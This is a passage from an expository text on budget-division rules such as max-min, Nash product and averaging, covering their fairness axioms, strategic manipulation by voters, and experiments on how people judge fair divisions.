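| Conditional utilitarian | *a* 20%, *b* 10%, *c* 10%, *d* 60% | 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 |
| Random priority | *a* 20%, *b* 17%, *c* 17%, *d* 47% | 0.47, 0.63, 0.37, 0.37, 0.63 |
| Nash product | *a* 40%, *d* 60% | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Max-min | *a* 50%, *d* 50% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

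Random priority puts even more money into *b* and *c*. Aziz and colleagues show that the conditional utilitarian rule is efficient whenever random priority is, and that it never gives lower total satisfaction. In one example with six voters, each voter's satisfaction is 0.5 under the conditional utilitarian rule and 0.44 under random priority. Random priority is also far harder to compute, because it averages over every possible order of the voters.

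The waste can be much larger with more people. In a version of Aziz and colleagues' worst case with 1,000 voters, 100 of them share a favourite project. Each of the other 900 approves 11 projects. One has 11 supporters, herself and ten of the 100, and the other ten have ten supporters each, all among the 900. She gives her slice to the project with 11 supporters because it has one more than the others, so 90% of the budget goes to projects like this. The 100 voters get 0.19 each and the 900 get 0.001 each. If the council instead spent two thirds of the budget on the shared favourite and spread the rest over the projects with ten supporters, the 100 would get 0.67 each and the 900 would get 0.0037 each, at least 3.5 times as much for everyone.

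With 1,000 voters, no division can give every voter more than 3.7 times the satisfaction they get under the conditional utilitarian rule. With 27 voters the limit is 1.4 times, and with four or fewer the rule is always efficient. The limit grows roughly with the cube root of the number of voters, so the guarantee is weak for a large city.

The table compares these rules on the main properties. Aziz and colleagues cover every rule except α = 2, and the entries for that rule follow from similar arguments.

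| Property | Utilitarian | Conditional utilitarian | Random priority | Nash product | α = 2 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual fair share | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimous fair share | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group fair share | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Average fair share | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
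| Core fair share | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Strict participation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decentralization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Strategyproof | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

If voters report their preferences honestly, the Nash product rule does best on this list. The conditional utilitarian rule lacks efficiency and two of the group guarantees, but it is strategyproof and easy to explain. Max-min does worse than both, mostly on properties that assume a group's size should matter.

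### When voters propose a full split

Approvals can't express that someone wants a library and a park, with twice as much money for the library. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Score*, study ballots on which each voter proposes a complete division of the budget. If voter *i* proposes a share $s_{ij}$ for project *j* and the council chooses $x_j$, her dissatisfaction is the distance

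$$d_i(x) = \sum_j |s_{ij} - x_j|$$

The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of these distances, and max-min minimises the largest one. The Nash product has no direct counterpart here, because it multiplies satisfactions, which must be positive.

Suppose three groups of equal size share a budget. Two want all of it to go to *a*, and one wants all of it to go to *b*. If *a* gets a share *x*, each of the first two groups is at a distance of 2(1 − *x*) from its preferred division, and the third is at a distance of 2*x*. The distances sum to 4 − 2*x*, so the utilitarian rule gives *a* the whole budget. Max-min makes the distances equal by splitting the budget 50/50. A simpler rule averages the proposals and gives 67% to *a* and 33% to *b*. When each group wants only one project, the average divides the budget in proportion to group size, so it matches the Nash product rule for approvals.

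With only two voters, the average minimises the largest distance because it lies halfway between their proposals. With more voters, the average and max-min can give very different results. Suppose a town has two projects and 100 residents, of whom one proposes nothing for the first project, another proposes the whole budget, and the other 98 propose 20%. With two projects, max-min picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest proposals, so the first project gets 50%, which nobody proposed. The average gives it 20.6%, and the utilitarian rule gives it 20%. Clone invariance looks especially bad here, since two people with extreme views determine the whole result.

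Elkind and colleagues test these and several other rules against ten axioms:

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Max-min | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each project's share lies between the lowest and highest proposals for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If everyone proposes the same share for a project, it gets that share | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If everyone wants a single project, shares match support | No | No | Yes |
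| If a fraction *q* of voters propose at least *r* for a project, it gets at least *qr* | No | No | Yes |
| A project's share depends only on the proposals for that project | No | No | Yes |
| Moving part of one's proposal to a project never lowers its share | Yes | No | Yes |
| If two districts separately reach the same division, so does their union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody does better by staying at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
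| Strategyproofness | Yes | No | No |

Max-min passes five of the ten and the average passes eight. The most surprising failure of max-min involves moving money towards a project. Suppose four voters propose these percentages for four projects:

- Voter 1 proposes 100, 0, 0, 0.
- Voter 2 proposes 50, 25, 25, 0.
- Voter 3 proposes 0, 50, 0, 50.
- Voter 4 proposes 0, 0, 50, 50.

Max-min chooses 50, 0, 0, 50, which puts everyone at a distance of 1. Now voter 1 changes her proposal to 50, 0, 0, 50. Keeping the same division would satisfy her completely but leave the other three at a distance of 1. Max-min therefore moves away from her proposal to bring the others closer, and chooses 20, 20, 20, 40, which puts all four at 0.8. Voter 1's change thus costs the fourth project a fifth of its money, even though she now wants it to have more.

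Elkind and colleagues favour the average, partly because it is easy to explain to people without technical training. They also prove that, with three or more projects, it is the only rule that treats voters alike, respects unanimous proposals for a project, and makes each project's share depend only on the proposals for it.

1. Suppose *k* voters propose *r* for *a*, one other voter proposes *r* for *b*, and all remaining money on the ballots is for *c*. Then *c* gets 1 − *h*(*k*) − *h*(1).
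2. Now let the voter who supported *b* propose *r* for *a* instead. Nobody's proposal for *c* has changed, so its share hasn't either, and *a* must get *h*(*k*) + *h*(1).
3. So each additional supporter adds *h*(1). When all *n* voters propose *r*, the project must get *r*, which makes *h*(1) equal to *r*/*n*.

Adding voters with different proposals works in the same way, and the result is the average.

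The weak point of this argument is the condition that a project's share depend only on the proposals for it. Elkind and colleagues call this condition demanding but defend it, because a project's backers could fairly complain if it lost money when voters changed their minds about other projects. Max-min can easily cause such a loss. If one voter wants only project A and two want only project B, each project gets half the budget. If one of B's voters switches to project C, A's share falls to a third, although nobody has changed their proposal for A.

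However, treating projects separately also makes the average inefficient. Suppose three voters propose 0/50/50, 50/50/0 and 0/0/100 for three projects. The average is 17/33/50. Switching to 0/50/50 would give the first voter exactly what she wants and leave the other two as far from their proposals as before. This loss is modest, and a council might accept it to have a rule that everyone can check. The average also gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Greger shows that with three or more projects, no rule can be efficient, strategyproof and fair when voters care about this distance.

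Rules that give voters no reason to exaggerate can also produce odd results. The independent markets rule, also in the comparison, is strategyproof and gives proportional shares when each voter wants only one project. But if one voter proposes 80/20/0 and another proposes 80/0/20, it gives the first project only 60%, even though both asked for 80%.

### Donors who want balance among charities

A minimum can also appear inside one person's preferences. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, study donors who each bring their own money and want all the charities they support to be well funded. A donor's satisfaction is the smallest amount that any of her approved charities receives:

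$$u_i = \min_{x \in A_i} \delta(x)$$

Here $\delta(x)$ is the money that goes to charity *x*. Economists call preferences of this kind Leontief. In the budget model, by contrast, a voter doesn't care how money is split among the projects she approves.

In their main example, one donor gives $900 and supports charities A, B and C, while another gives $100 and supports C and D.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
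|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the charity both support | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Each donor splits her own money equally | $300 | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| Equal amounts for all charities | $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Brandt and colleagues' rule | $300 | $300 | $300 | $100 |

The first row would be the only efficient choice if donors cared only about the total going to charities they support, but it leaves three of the four charities with nothing. In the second row, the donor with $100 would rather have given all of it to D, because C already had plenty.

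The division in the last row is an equilibrium, meaning neither donor could do better by redirecting her own money. Brandt and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one such division. It is also the Nash product division when each donor's satisfaction is weighted by her contribution. Donors reach it if they keep taking turns redirecting their own money in the way they each like best. Unlike the Nash product rule for approvals, this rule is strategyproof, even against groups of donors who misreport together.

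Max-min among the donors compares one donor's satisfaction with another's, whereas the minimum in the formula compares only the charities that one donor supports. If the council pooled the $1,000 and maximised the lower of the two donors' satisfactions, every charity would get $250. Both donors would then have a satisfaction of 250, but $150 of the first donor's money would go to D, which she doesn't support. A donor may want balance among her own charities without agreeing to fund others.

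The conflict between the rules disappears if each donor's money may go only to charities she approves. Brandt and colleagues show that, under this restriction, leximin among the donors, leximin among the charities and the Nash product all give the same division, as do infinitely many other welfare measures between the Nash product and max-min. Donors then don't need to agree on how much they dislike inequality, because each donor's contribution already determines how much she can claim.

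That agreement depends on donors caring equally about all the charities they support. Suppose two donors give $30 each. The first wants charity *y* to have twice as much as *x*, and the second wants *y* and *z* to have equal amounts. Leximin among the charities gives each charity $20. Leximin among the donors gives $15 to *x*, $30 to *y* and $15 to *z*, and the Nash product gives $12, $24 and $24.

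Unequal preferences don't always hurt small charities, though. In another of Brandt and colleagues' examples, ten donors give $30 each. Each donor cares about a different rare disease and wants its charity to have half as much as the charity for a common disease. If each donor could pick only one charity, the common disease would get all $300. If they each split their own money two to one, the common disease would get $200 and each rare disease $10. The equilibrium gives the common disease $50 and each rare disease $25, which is the two-to-one ratio every donor wanted.

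## Can a group gain by misstating its preferences?

The divisions so far assume that voters fill in their ballots honestly. Under max-min, a voter can sometimes do better by lying, because the rule moves money towards whoever looks worst served. If one of her projects will be funded anyway because other people voted for it, she can leave it off her ballot, appear worse served than she is, and draw money to something else she likes.

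### Hiding a project that others will fund

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz and colleagues give an example with seven voters:

- Voters 1 and 2 approve only *a*.
- Voters 3, 4 and 5 approve *a* and *b*.
- Voter 6 approves *b* and *c*.
- Voter 7 approves only *c*.

Voters 1 and 7 have no project in common, so no division can give everyone more than 1/2. Max-min reaches that level by splitting the budget between *a* and *c*. Now suppose voter 6 reports only *b*. Each project is then the only choice on someone's ballot, so max-min gives each a third. Voter 6 still benefits from *c*, which stays funded because of voter 7's ballot, so her true satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Voters 1, 2 and 7 fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

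The same trick works in the town with the school, where max-min gives half the budget to the park and half to the school if everyone votes honestly. If one of the 30 library supporters leaves the school off her ballot, she appears to want only the library, and max-min has to fund the library separately. A clinic supporter can get the clinic funded in the same way.

| Who hides the school | Division | Park group | Library group | Clinic group |
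|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | park and school, 1/2 each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One library supporter | park, library and school, 1/3 each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One clinic supporter | park, clinic and school, 1/3 each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One of each | park, library and clinic, 1/3 each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A single lie never leaves the liar's own group worse off, whatever the other group does. But if both groups try it, the school loses its funding and everyone is no better off than before it was proposed. Group size doesn't matter because max-min is clone invariant, so one false ballot would have the same effect in a town of a million people.

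A group takes a risk if all its members lie. If all 30 library supporters hid their support for the school, only the clinic group's ballots would include it. The school and the clinic would then tie, and a tie-break in favour of the clinic would leave the library group with 0.33.

Under max-min, a voter never gains by falsely approving extra projects, because this makes her look better served than she is. She can gain by lying only if she hides her approval of a project she likes. Brandl and colleagues point out that under the Nash product rule, falsely approving extra projects can help.

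### Why every efficient rule that gives everyone something has this problem

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by lying. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved in 2005 that no efficient, strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and all projects alike can guarantee everyone a satisfaction of 1/*n*. Their result applies when there are at least five voters and 17 projects. They conjectured that such a rule can't even guarantee everyone more than zero.

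Brandl and colleagues found a short proof of this for five voters and four projects. Suppose a rule is efficient, treats voters and projects alike, and always gives every voter something. The voters approve these projects:

- Voter 1 approves only *a*.
- Voter 2 approves *a* and *c*.
- Voter 3 approves *a* and *d*.
- Voter 4 approves *b* and *c*.
- Voter 5 approves *a* and *b*.

The proof has three steps:

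1. Swapping the names of *b* and *c* turns voter 2's ballot into voter 5's and the reverse, and changes nothing else. So *b* and *c* get equal amounts. Voter 4 approves only those two, so both get some money. Voter 5 doesn't approve *c*, so her satisfaction is below 1.
2. Now let voter 5 report *b* and *d* instead. By the same reasoning, *c* and *d* get equal amounts. If they got any money at all, moving *c*'s money to *a* and *d*'s money to *b* would help voter 1 and hurt nobody. An efficient rule therefore gives them nothing.
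3. The whole budget goes to *a* and *b*, the two projects that voter 5 really likes. Her satisfaction is 1, so the lie has paid off.

Under max-min, this lie raises her satisfaction from 0.75 to 1.

In 2021 Brandl and colleagues dropped the assumption that the rule treats all voters alike and all projects alike. They proved that with at least six voters and four projects, no rule can be efficient, be strategyproof and guarantee every voter something. Whether a division is efficient, and whether everyone gets something, depends only on which projects receive money, not on how much. The researchers also counted a lie as successful only if it raised the voter's satisfaction from zero to a positive amount, or from less than 1 to 1 (full satisfaction). That left a finite problem, and a computer found the proof using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a long list of yes-or-no conditions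 can all hold together.

The proof starts from six voters whose approved projects are {*b*}, {*c*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*}. Because the first two voters each approve only one project, the rule must fund both *b* and *c*. It can't also fund both *a* and *d*, because moving that money to *b* and *c* would help the first two voters and hurt nobody. Three possible sets of funded projects remain. The proof then changes one ballot at a time, passing through 386 sets of ballots and using strategyproofness to restrict what the rule can do, until each possibility leads to a contradiction.

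A council that wants an efficient budget with something for every group has to accept that groups can sometimes gain by lying, or find a way to penalize lies.

### Shutting people out of projects they claim to dislike

One way to prevent such gains is to stop people from using any project they left off their ballots. In the seven-voter example, voter 6 would then have access to *b* but not to *c*, and her lie would give her 1/3 instead of the 1/2 she gets by being honest. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues prove that with this restriction no individual can gain by lying under max-min, a property they call excludable strategyproofness.

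The main step concerns a voter who hides some of her projects. With exclusion, her lie is worth only what her ballot says it is worth, so compare that amount with what honesty would give her:

- **She is among the least satisfied, judging by the false ballots.** Adding the missing projects to her ballot can only raise the lowest level, so honesty gives her at least as much.
- **Other voters are below her.** If her honest ballot made it possible to raise the lowest level, a small step in the same direction would have raised it under the false ballot too, because she had satisfaction to spare. So honesty doesn't change that level. Leximin moves on to the next one, where the same argument applies, until it reaches hers.

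The condition fits a club, which can turn away members who said they couldn't attend a meeting. It also fits cable television, but not over-the-air broadcasts. A town could refuse someone a library card, but it would struggle to keep her out of an open park and couldn't stop her from benefiting from street lighting. The town would also need to know how each resident voted, which rules out a secret ballot. A resident who forgot to tick the library would lose access even if letting her in cost nothing.

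Exclusion also doesn't stop a group from sacrificing one of its members. If a library supporter hides her support for the school and the town bars her from using it, her satisfaction falls from 0.50 to 0.33, but the other 29 members' satisfaction rises to 0.67. They could easily compensate her, or the members could take turns misreporting.

Private goods meet the condition automatically, because someone who says she doesn't want an object doesn't receive it. *Multi-unit assignment under dichotomous preferences* (Ortega, 2020) studies people who find each object either acceptable or not and can receive several. In that setting, the egalitarian solution is strategyproof even against groups. But the Nash product rule for public projects can be manipulated even with exclusion.

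### The largest possible gain

Since some lying is unavoidable, it matters how much a liar can gain. Aziz and colleagues measure this with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which any voter could multiply her satisfaction by misreporting. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1, while the ratio for max-min grows in proportion to the number of projects.

The smallest case of their construction has nine voters and eight projects. Each cell below stands for one voter, who approves the project at the top of the column and those in the cell:

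| *x1* | *x2* | *x3* |
|---|---|---|
| *y1* to *y5* (the liar) | *y1* | *y1* |
| *y2* | *y2* | *y2* |
| *y3*, *y4* | *y4*, *y5* | *y3*, *y5* |

With honest ballots, max-min gives a third of the budget to each *x* project, and everyone has a satisfaction of 1/3. If the liar reports only *y1*, that division would appear to leave her with nothing, so max-min switches to the *y* projects. It gives 2/7 of the budget each to *y1* and *y2*, and 1/7 to each of the other three *y* projects. The liar likes all five, so her actual satisfaction rises to 1, while everyone else's falls to 2/7.

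In larger versions of this example with *m* projects, lying multiplies the liar's satisfaction by (*m* − 2)/2. The factor cannot exceed *m*, because max-min gives every honest voter a satisfaction of at least 1/*m*.

Under the Nash product rule, no voter can more than double her satisfaction. The proof uses the inequality from earlier sections, by which the ratios $v_i/u_i$ add up to at most *n* when *u* is the Nash product division and *v* is any other:

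1. Compare the Nash product division with a voter to the one the rule would choose without her. The others' ratios add up to at most *n*, so their product is at most $\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}$, which is less than *e*, about 2.72. So whatever ballot she casts, the product of the others' satisfactions stays above 1/*e* of its highest possible value.
2. Now let *u* be the honest division and *v* the one after her lie. By step 1, the product of the others' ratios $v_j/u_j$ is more than 1/*e*.
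3. If her own ratio were more than 2, the others' ratios would add up to less than *n* − 2. Their product would then be less than $\left(\frac{n-2}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}$, which is below 1/*e*. That contradicts step 2.

A group also cannot more than double every member's satisfaction by lying. But smaller gains are common. In the seven-voter example, voter 6 raises her satisfaction under the Nash product rule from 0.33 to 0.43 by lying.

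Aziz and colleagues also show that several large classes of rules can't improve on a ratio of 2. These include every rule that meets average fair share and every prioritarian rule, meaning any with inequality aversion α above 0. In the worst case, a rule with α just above 0 is no safer than one with α = 1, although under the utilitarian rule, where α is exactly 0, no group can gain by lying.

A council could lower the ratio by ignoring people's stated preferences when dividing most of the budget. With ten projects, for instance, it could divide 10/11 of the budget equally among them and the remaining 1/11 by the Nash product rule. The ratio would then be at most 4/3, but the division would lose most of the rule's fairness and efficiency.

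### Gains in simulated elections

Aziz and colleagues also simulated elections with 10 projects and between 10 and 100 voters. They ran 1,000 elections for each number of voters under each of three models. In the independent model, voters approve each project with 30% probability. In the spatial model, as in the simulations of total satisfaction, voters approve projects close to them. In the ranking model, each voter has a noisy version of one shared ranking and approves a random number of projects from the top.

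For every voter, the researchers tried every possible false ballot and recorded the largest factor by which anybody could gain. The table gives the average of this factor for 100 voters, followed by the share of elections in which at least one voter could gain:

| Rule | Independent | Spatial | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 1.74 (97%) | 1.74 (100%) | 1.73 (99%) |
| Nash product | 1.12 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.11 (100%) |
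| Fair utilitarian | 1.17 (92%) | 1.14 (75%) | 1.10 (70%) |
| Maximum payment | 2.52 (99%) | 1.79 (89%) | 1.29 (90%) |

The last two rules take projects one at a time and spend each voter's 1/*n* share on a popular project she approves. The fair utilitarian rule also gives increasing weight to voters whose shares are still unspent.

In simulations, at least one voter could nearly always gain by misstating their preferences under both max-min and the Nash product rule. The voter with the most to gain in each election gained about 74% under max-min and 11% to 18% under the Nash product rule, though a typical voter would gain less. The largest gain in any simulation was by a factor of 3.61 under max-min and 1.64 under the Nash product rule. The fair utilitarian rule has a worst-case ratio that grows with the number of voters, but it did much better than that in the simulations.

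Max-min may become harder to manipulate in large elections. Once every project is some voter's only choice, the rule must produce the equal split described earlier, however many voters support each project, so lying is pointless. In the independent model, the chance of this is only about 3% with 100 voters, but it rises quickly as the number of voters grows.

### Charging voters for their influence

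A budgeting rule can also use money to make honest reporting worthwhile. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) has each resident propose both a division of the budget and a tax that everyone would pay. Suppose three residents share an initial budget of $100. A resident who proposes a tax of $20 each and a 20/30/50 split among three services wants to spend $32, $48 and $80 of the resulting $160.

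The council infers from these proposals how much each resident values each service compared with money. It chooses the tax and division with the highest total satisfaction, then charges each resident for the harm her ballot does to others. If the others' satisfaction could have totaled 94 without her and totals 90 with her, she makes a payment that lowers her own satisfaction by 4. Her satisfaction after paying equals everybody's total minus the 94, which she can't influence. She therefore does best by voting honestly, because that helps the council find the highest total.

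The mechanism needs several conditions:

- Residents vote on the tax as well as the division, because their answers show what money is worth to them.
- Each extra dollar for a service adds less than the one before, and the council knows the shape of this curve. Residents may differ only in how much weight they give each service and money.
- The council can charge individuals. Wagner and Meir prove that the payments become negligible in large populations if satisfaction depends on spending per person and there is a single best outcome. Under a further technical condition, the council can replace them with small discounts.

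The second condition is the hardest to meet, and Wagner and Meir accept that any such curves would be approximations at best. They still prefer these curves to the common assumption that a voter cares only about how far the result is from her ideal division. A parent whose ideal is 60% for schools, 30% for parks and 10% for buses might well prefer 70/20/10 to 60/20/20, although both are equally far from her ideal. A rule that is strategyproof when voters care only about distance could therefore give her a reason to misstate her preferences.

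The council can make the result more egalitarian by adding a bonus for divisions it considers fair, and honesty remains a best strategy. But the bonus can't depend on the ballots, so it can't push the budget towards equality among the groups that actually voted. Wagner and Meir's version instead favours the division that is best for the worst-off possible voter, someone who cares only about whichever service is doing worst. If every service benefits equally from the same money, that division funds them all equally. In the town without the school, this is the max-min division. With the school, it gives each project a quarter of the budget and leaves the park group with 0.25 instead of 0.50.

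Groups can still gain by lying together under the basic version without a bonus. Wagner and Meir doubt that such pacts would last because, under mild further assumptions, each member would do strictly better by voting honestly, whatever ballots the others cast.

### What a liar needs to know

The simulated liars know every other ballot and can test up to 1,022 alternatives to their own. Aziz and colleagues suggest that, in practice, learning other people's preferences and working out a good lie may take more effort than the gain is worth, but they don't test this on real voters. Their argument is stronger for the Nash product rule, where gains are small, than for max-min. In the town with the school, a library supporter needs to know only that the clinic group also wants the school, which she could learn from a neighbour or from last year's results. She can't easily learn whether a clinic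 supporter is planning the same lie, and if one is, her own lie gains her nothing.

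## Do people judge max-min divisions fair?

In experiments, many people will give up some total satisfaction to help whoever is worst off, but few will give up an unlimited amount. How much they will give up depends on what the benefit is, how much everyone else loses and what their own position is. An outsider has nothing to lose from the division she picks, someone who doesn't yet know which position she will hold has to think about her own risk, and a voter already knows which project she wants.

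### Outsiders looking for a compromise

Moore and colleagues asked US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to advise an imaginary health department. Each scenario had three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people, and participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
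|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The utilitarian rule picks the second proposal and the Nash product rule picks the third. Other versions replaced the dollars with days of waiting, minutes of travel or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. The table shows how the answers split in scenarios where the two rules disagree:

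| Visual aid | Nash product's choice | Sum's choice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |
| Bar chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| 3D chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |

The bar chart displays each proposal's sum as an area, which should have increased support for the sum, yet support for the Nash product was highest among people who saw this chart. The answers given without charts are noisy. When the same proposal was best under both rules, only 42% of those answers picked it, compared with 33% for random guessing and between 64% and 76% for answers given with charts. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave answers that matched the Nash product over the sum even more often than people's did.

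This is strong evidence against the sum, but no evidence against max-min. Every outcome in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. With those values, the sum and the Nash product can disagree outright only when one proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and another gives 51 to all three. Max-min, like the Nash product, picks the second proposal. Leximin and the Nash product rank all the proposals possible with these values in the same order, so no answer could favour one over the other.

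Moore and colleagues also used scenarios with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101, where the two rules can conflict. For example, max-min ranks 20 for every group above 15, 80 and 80, while the Nash product ranks them the other way around. The researchers report a strong preference for the Nash product over max-min across both sets of scenarios. This is the most direct evidence against max-min here, but its strength is hard to judge because they published the comparison as a chart without the counts.

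A similar problem affects their test of a sum with a penalty for inequality. People preferred the Nash product whenever the two rules gave different results, but at two of the penalty levels the results never differed, so the answers can't show which rule people had in mind. The participants were also unusual, because only 20% of those who took the qualifying test in reading charts passed. And the word "compromise" may have steered them towards the even split.

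### One drink for two guests

Another experiment supported max-min. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked people to play a hotel manager who serves one drink to a room with two guests. As with a park, both guests get the same thing but may enjoy it to different degrees. In one problem, the guests' enjoyment of the four drinks was 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, and 2 and 12. The second drink is the max-min choice because it has the highest minimum, 5. The third has the highest sum, 15, and the highest Nash product.

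Each participant solved 20 such problems, and about 35 people took part in each version. The researchers compared the choices with random ones on several scales. In the basic version, the choices were 19.7 standard errors above random on the minimum, 11.2 on the total and 10.9 on equality. Max-min also fitted the choices best whether the guests were friends or strangers, and when the manager was a robot.

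When participants served three drinks in a row to the same guests, they seemed to consider the whole sequence. Their choices again fitted max-min best when measured by each guest's total enjoyment, and were no better than random at raising the guests' combined total. So people may accept an unequal result once if the other group gets its turn later, such as when a club divides its meetings between time slots or a council divides a budget every year.

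Gates and colleagues did not include the Nash product among the rules they tested. They also used numbers small enough to add easily, so protecting the worse-off guest usually lowered the total only slightly. In the example, it lowers the total by 2 points out of 15. In the earlier town with 91 park supporters, the max-min total is 89% below the highest total, and an experiment with drinks is weak evidence about whether people would accept that loss.

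### How much may the others lose?

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin varied this cost in experiments they published in 2002. In two of their games, a third person decided how much money two others would get:

- Given a choice between 400 each and a split of 750 and 375, 54% chose the unequal split.
- Given a choice between 400 each and a split of 1,200 and 0, 82% chose 400 each.

In both games, max-min picks the equal split and the sum picks the unequal one. The Nash product favors the majority's choice in both. In the first game, 750 × 375 is more than 400 × 400, and in the second, the unequal split gives one person 0, so its product is 0. But each game had fewer than 25 choosers, and in the first game nearly half of them would have taken 350 from one person to give another 25.

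In another of their games, the chooser got 400 either way and decided whether the other person got 400 or 750. About 69% of choosers picked 750, even though the other person then had more than they did. Leximin also selects 750, but a rule based only on equality would select 400.

Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) asked people to choose between three ways of paying a group of three. The chooser was in the middle and got the same amount in all of them:

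| Highest earner | Chooser | Lowest earner | Total | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 18.4 | 40% |
| 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 18.0 | 24% |
| 7.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 37% |

The last row has the highest minimum and the highest product, but slightly more people chose the row with the highest total. When the researchers changed the amounts so that one option had both the highest total and the highest minimum, 84% chose it. Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied in 2006 that most participants were students of economics and business, who care more about the total than other people do.

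### Needs and tastes

The strongest support for max-min comes from a question about health. Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel (1984) asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between two people, Jones and Smith, who both need a certain vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 from each grapefruit or avocado. Other applicants answered a version about taste, in which the same proportions described how much Jones and Smith would pay for each fruit.

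| Division | Jones gets | Smith gets | Chosen for needs | Chosen for tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind to both | 600 | 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruits to Jones, the rest to Smith | 600 | 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruits to Jones, the rest to Smith | 800 | 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruits to Jones, the rest to Smith | 900 | 750 | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruits to Jones, the rest to Smith | 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 35% |

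The max-min division gives both people 800. The division in the last row has the highest total and the highest product. Hardly anyone chose it when the fruit was medicine, but it was the most popular answer when the fruit was a matter of taste.

These results are evidence against the view that people consistently follow the Nash product, or any other rule based only on numbers. The numbers were the same in both versions, so the respondents must have cared about what they meant. The difficulty with Oscar's low numbers was also about what they meant. In a further version of the health question, Smith's body absorbed even less of the vitamin, so max-min gave him more of the fruit, and most respondents still chose the max-min division. They might well have been less generous if he had been a fussy eater instead.

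Research on dividing private goods also gives max-min some support. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites a 2016 study by Kobi Gal and colleagues about housemates dividing rent. People found envy-free divisions, in which nobody prefers someone else's share to her own, significantly fairer when they also met the maximin criterion. Several envy-free divisions usually exist in such cases, so max-min is only needed to choose among options that already pass another test of fairness.

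### Choosing before knowing one's income

Rawls argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree on the difference principle. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested this with groups of five students. Each group learned about several principles for distributing income, discussed them and tried to agree unanimously on one. Each student then drew an income class at random from a distribution that fitted the group's principle, and received $1 for every $10,000 of that income.

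The researchers explained the principles with examples like this one:

| Income class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average of the classes | $21,600 | $20,000 | $21,200 | $18,200 |

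Someone who wants the highest average chooses A, and someone who wants the highest minimum chooses D. A third principle maximises the average subject to a floor set by the group. With a floor of $14,000, it selects C, where the lowest income is $1,000 lower than in D and the average is $3,000 higher. A fourth principle limits the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

By 1992, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had results from 81 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland. Every group reached agreement. Of these, 63 chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum, 10 chose to maximize the average alone, and 7 chose the limit on the gap. Only one group chose to maximize the minimum.

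This is good evidence that people like floors, but weaker evidence against Rawls. At the experiment's exchange rate, the lowest income in A was worth $1.20 and the lowest in D $1.50. Nobody risked an outcome she couldn't live with, so Rawls's argument from caution doesn't apply. It usually doesn't apply to a town budget either. The groups also agreed on how high the floor should be, although Rawls expected endless dispute about it. But they agreed before they knew who would be poor, whereas a town's residents already know which groups they belong to.

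Other experiments had similar results. Justin Bruner (2018) compared Rawls's principle with Harsanyi's. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, people maximised total utility rather than the position of the least advantaged. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) found that people who didn't know which share would be theirs divided money more equally than people who knew, but only 13.7% followed the difference principle.

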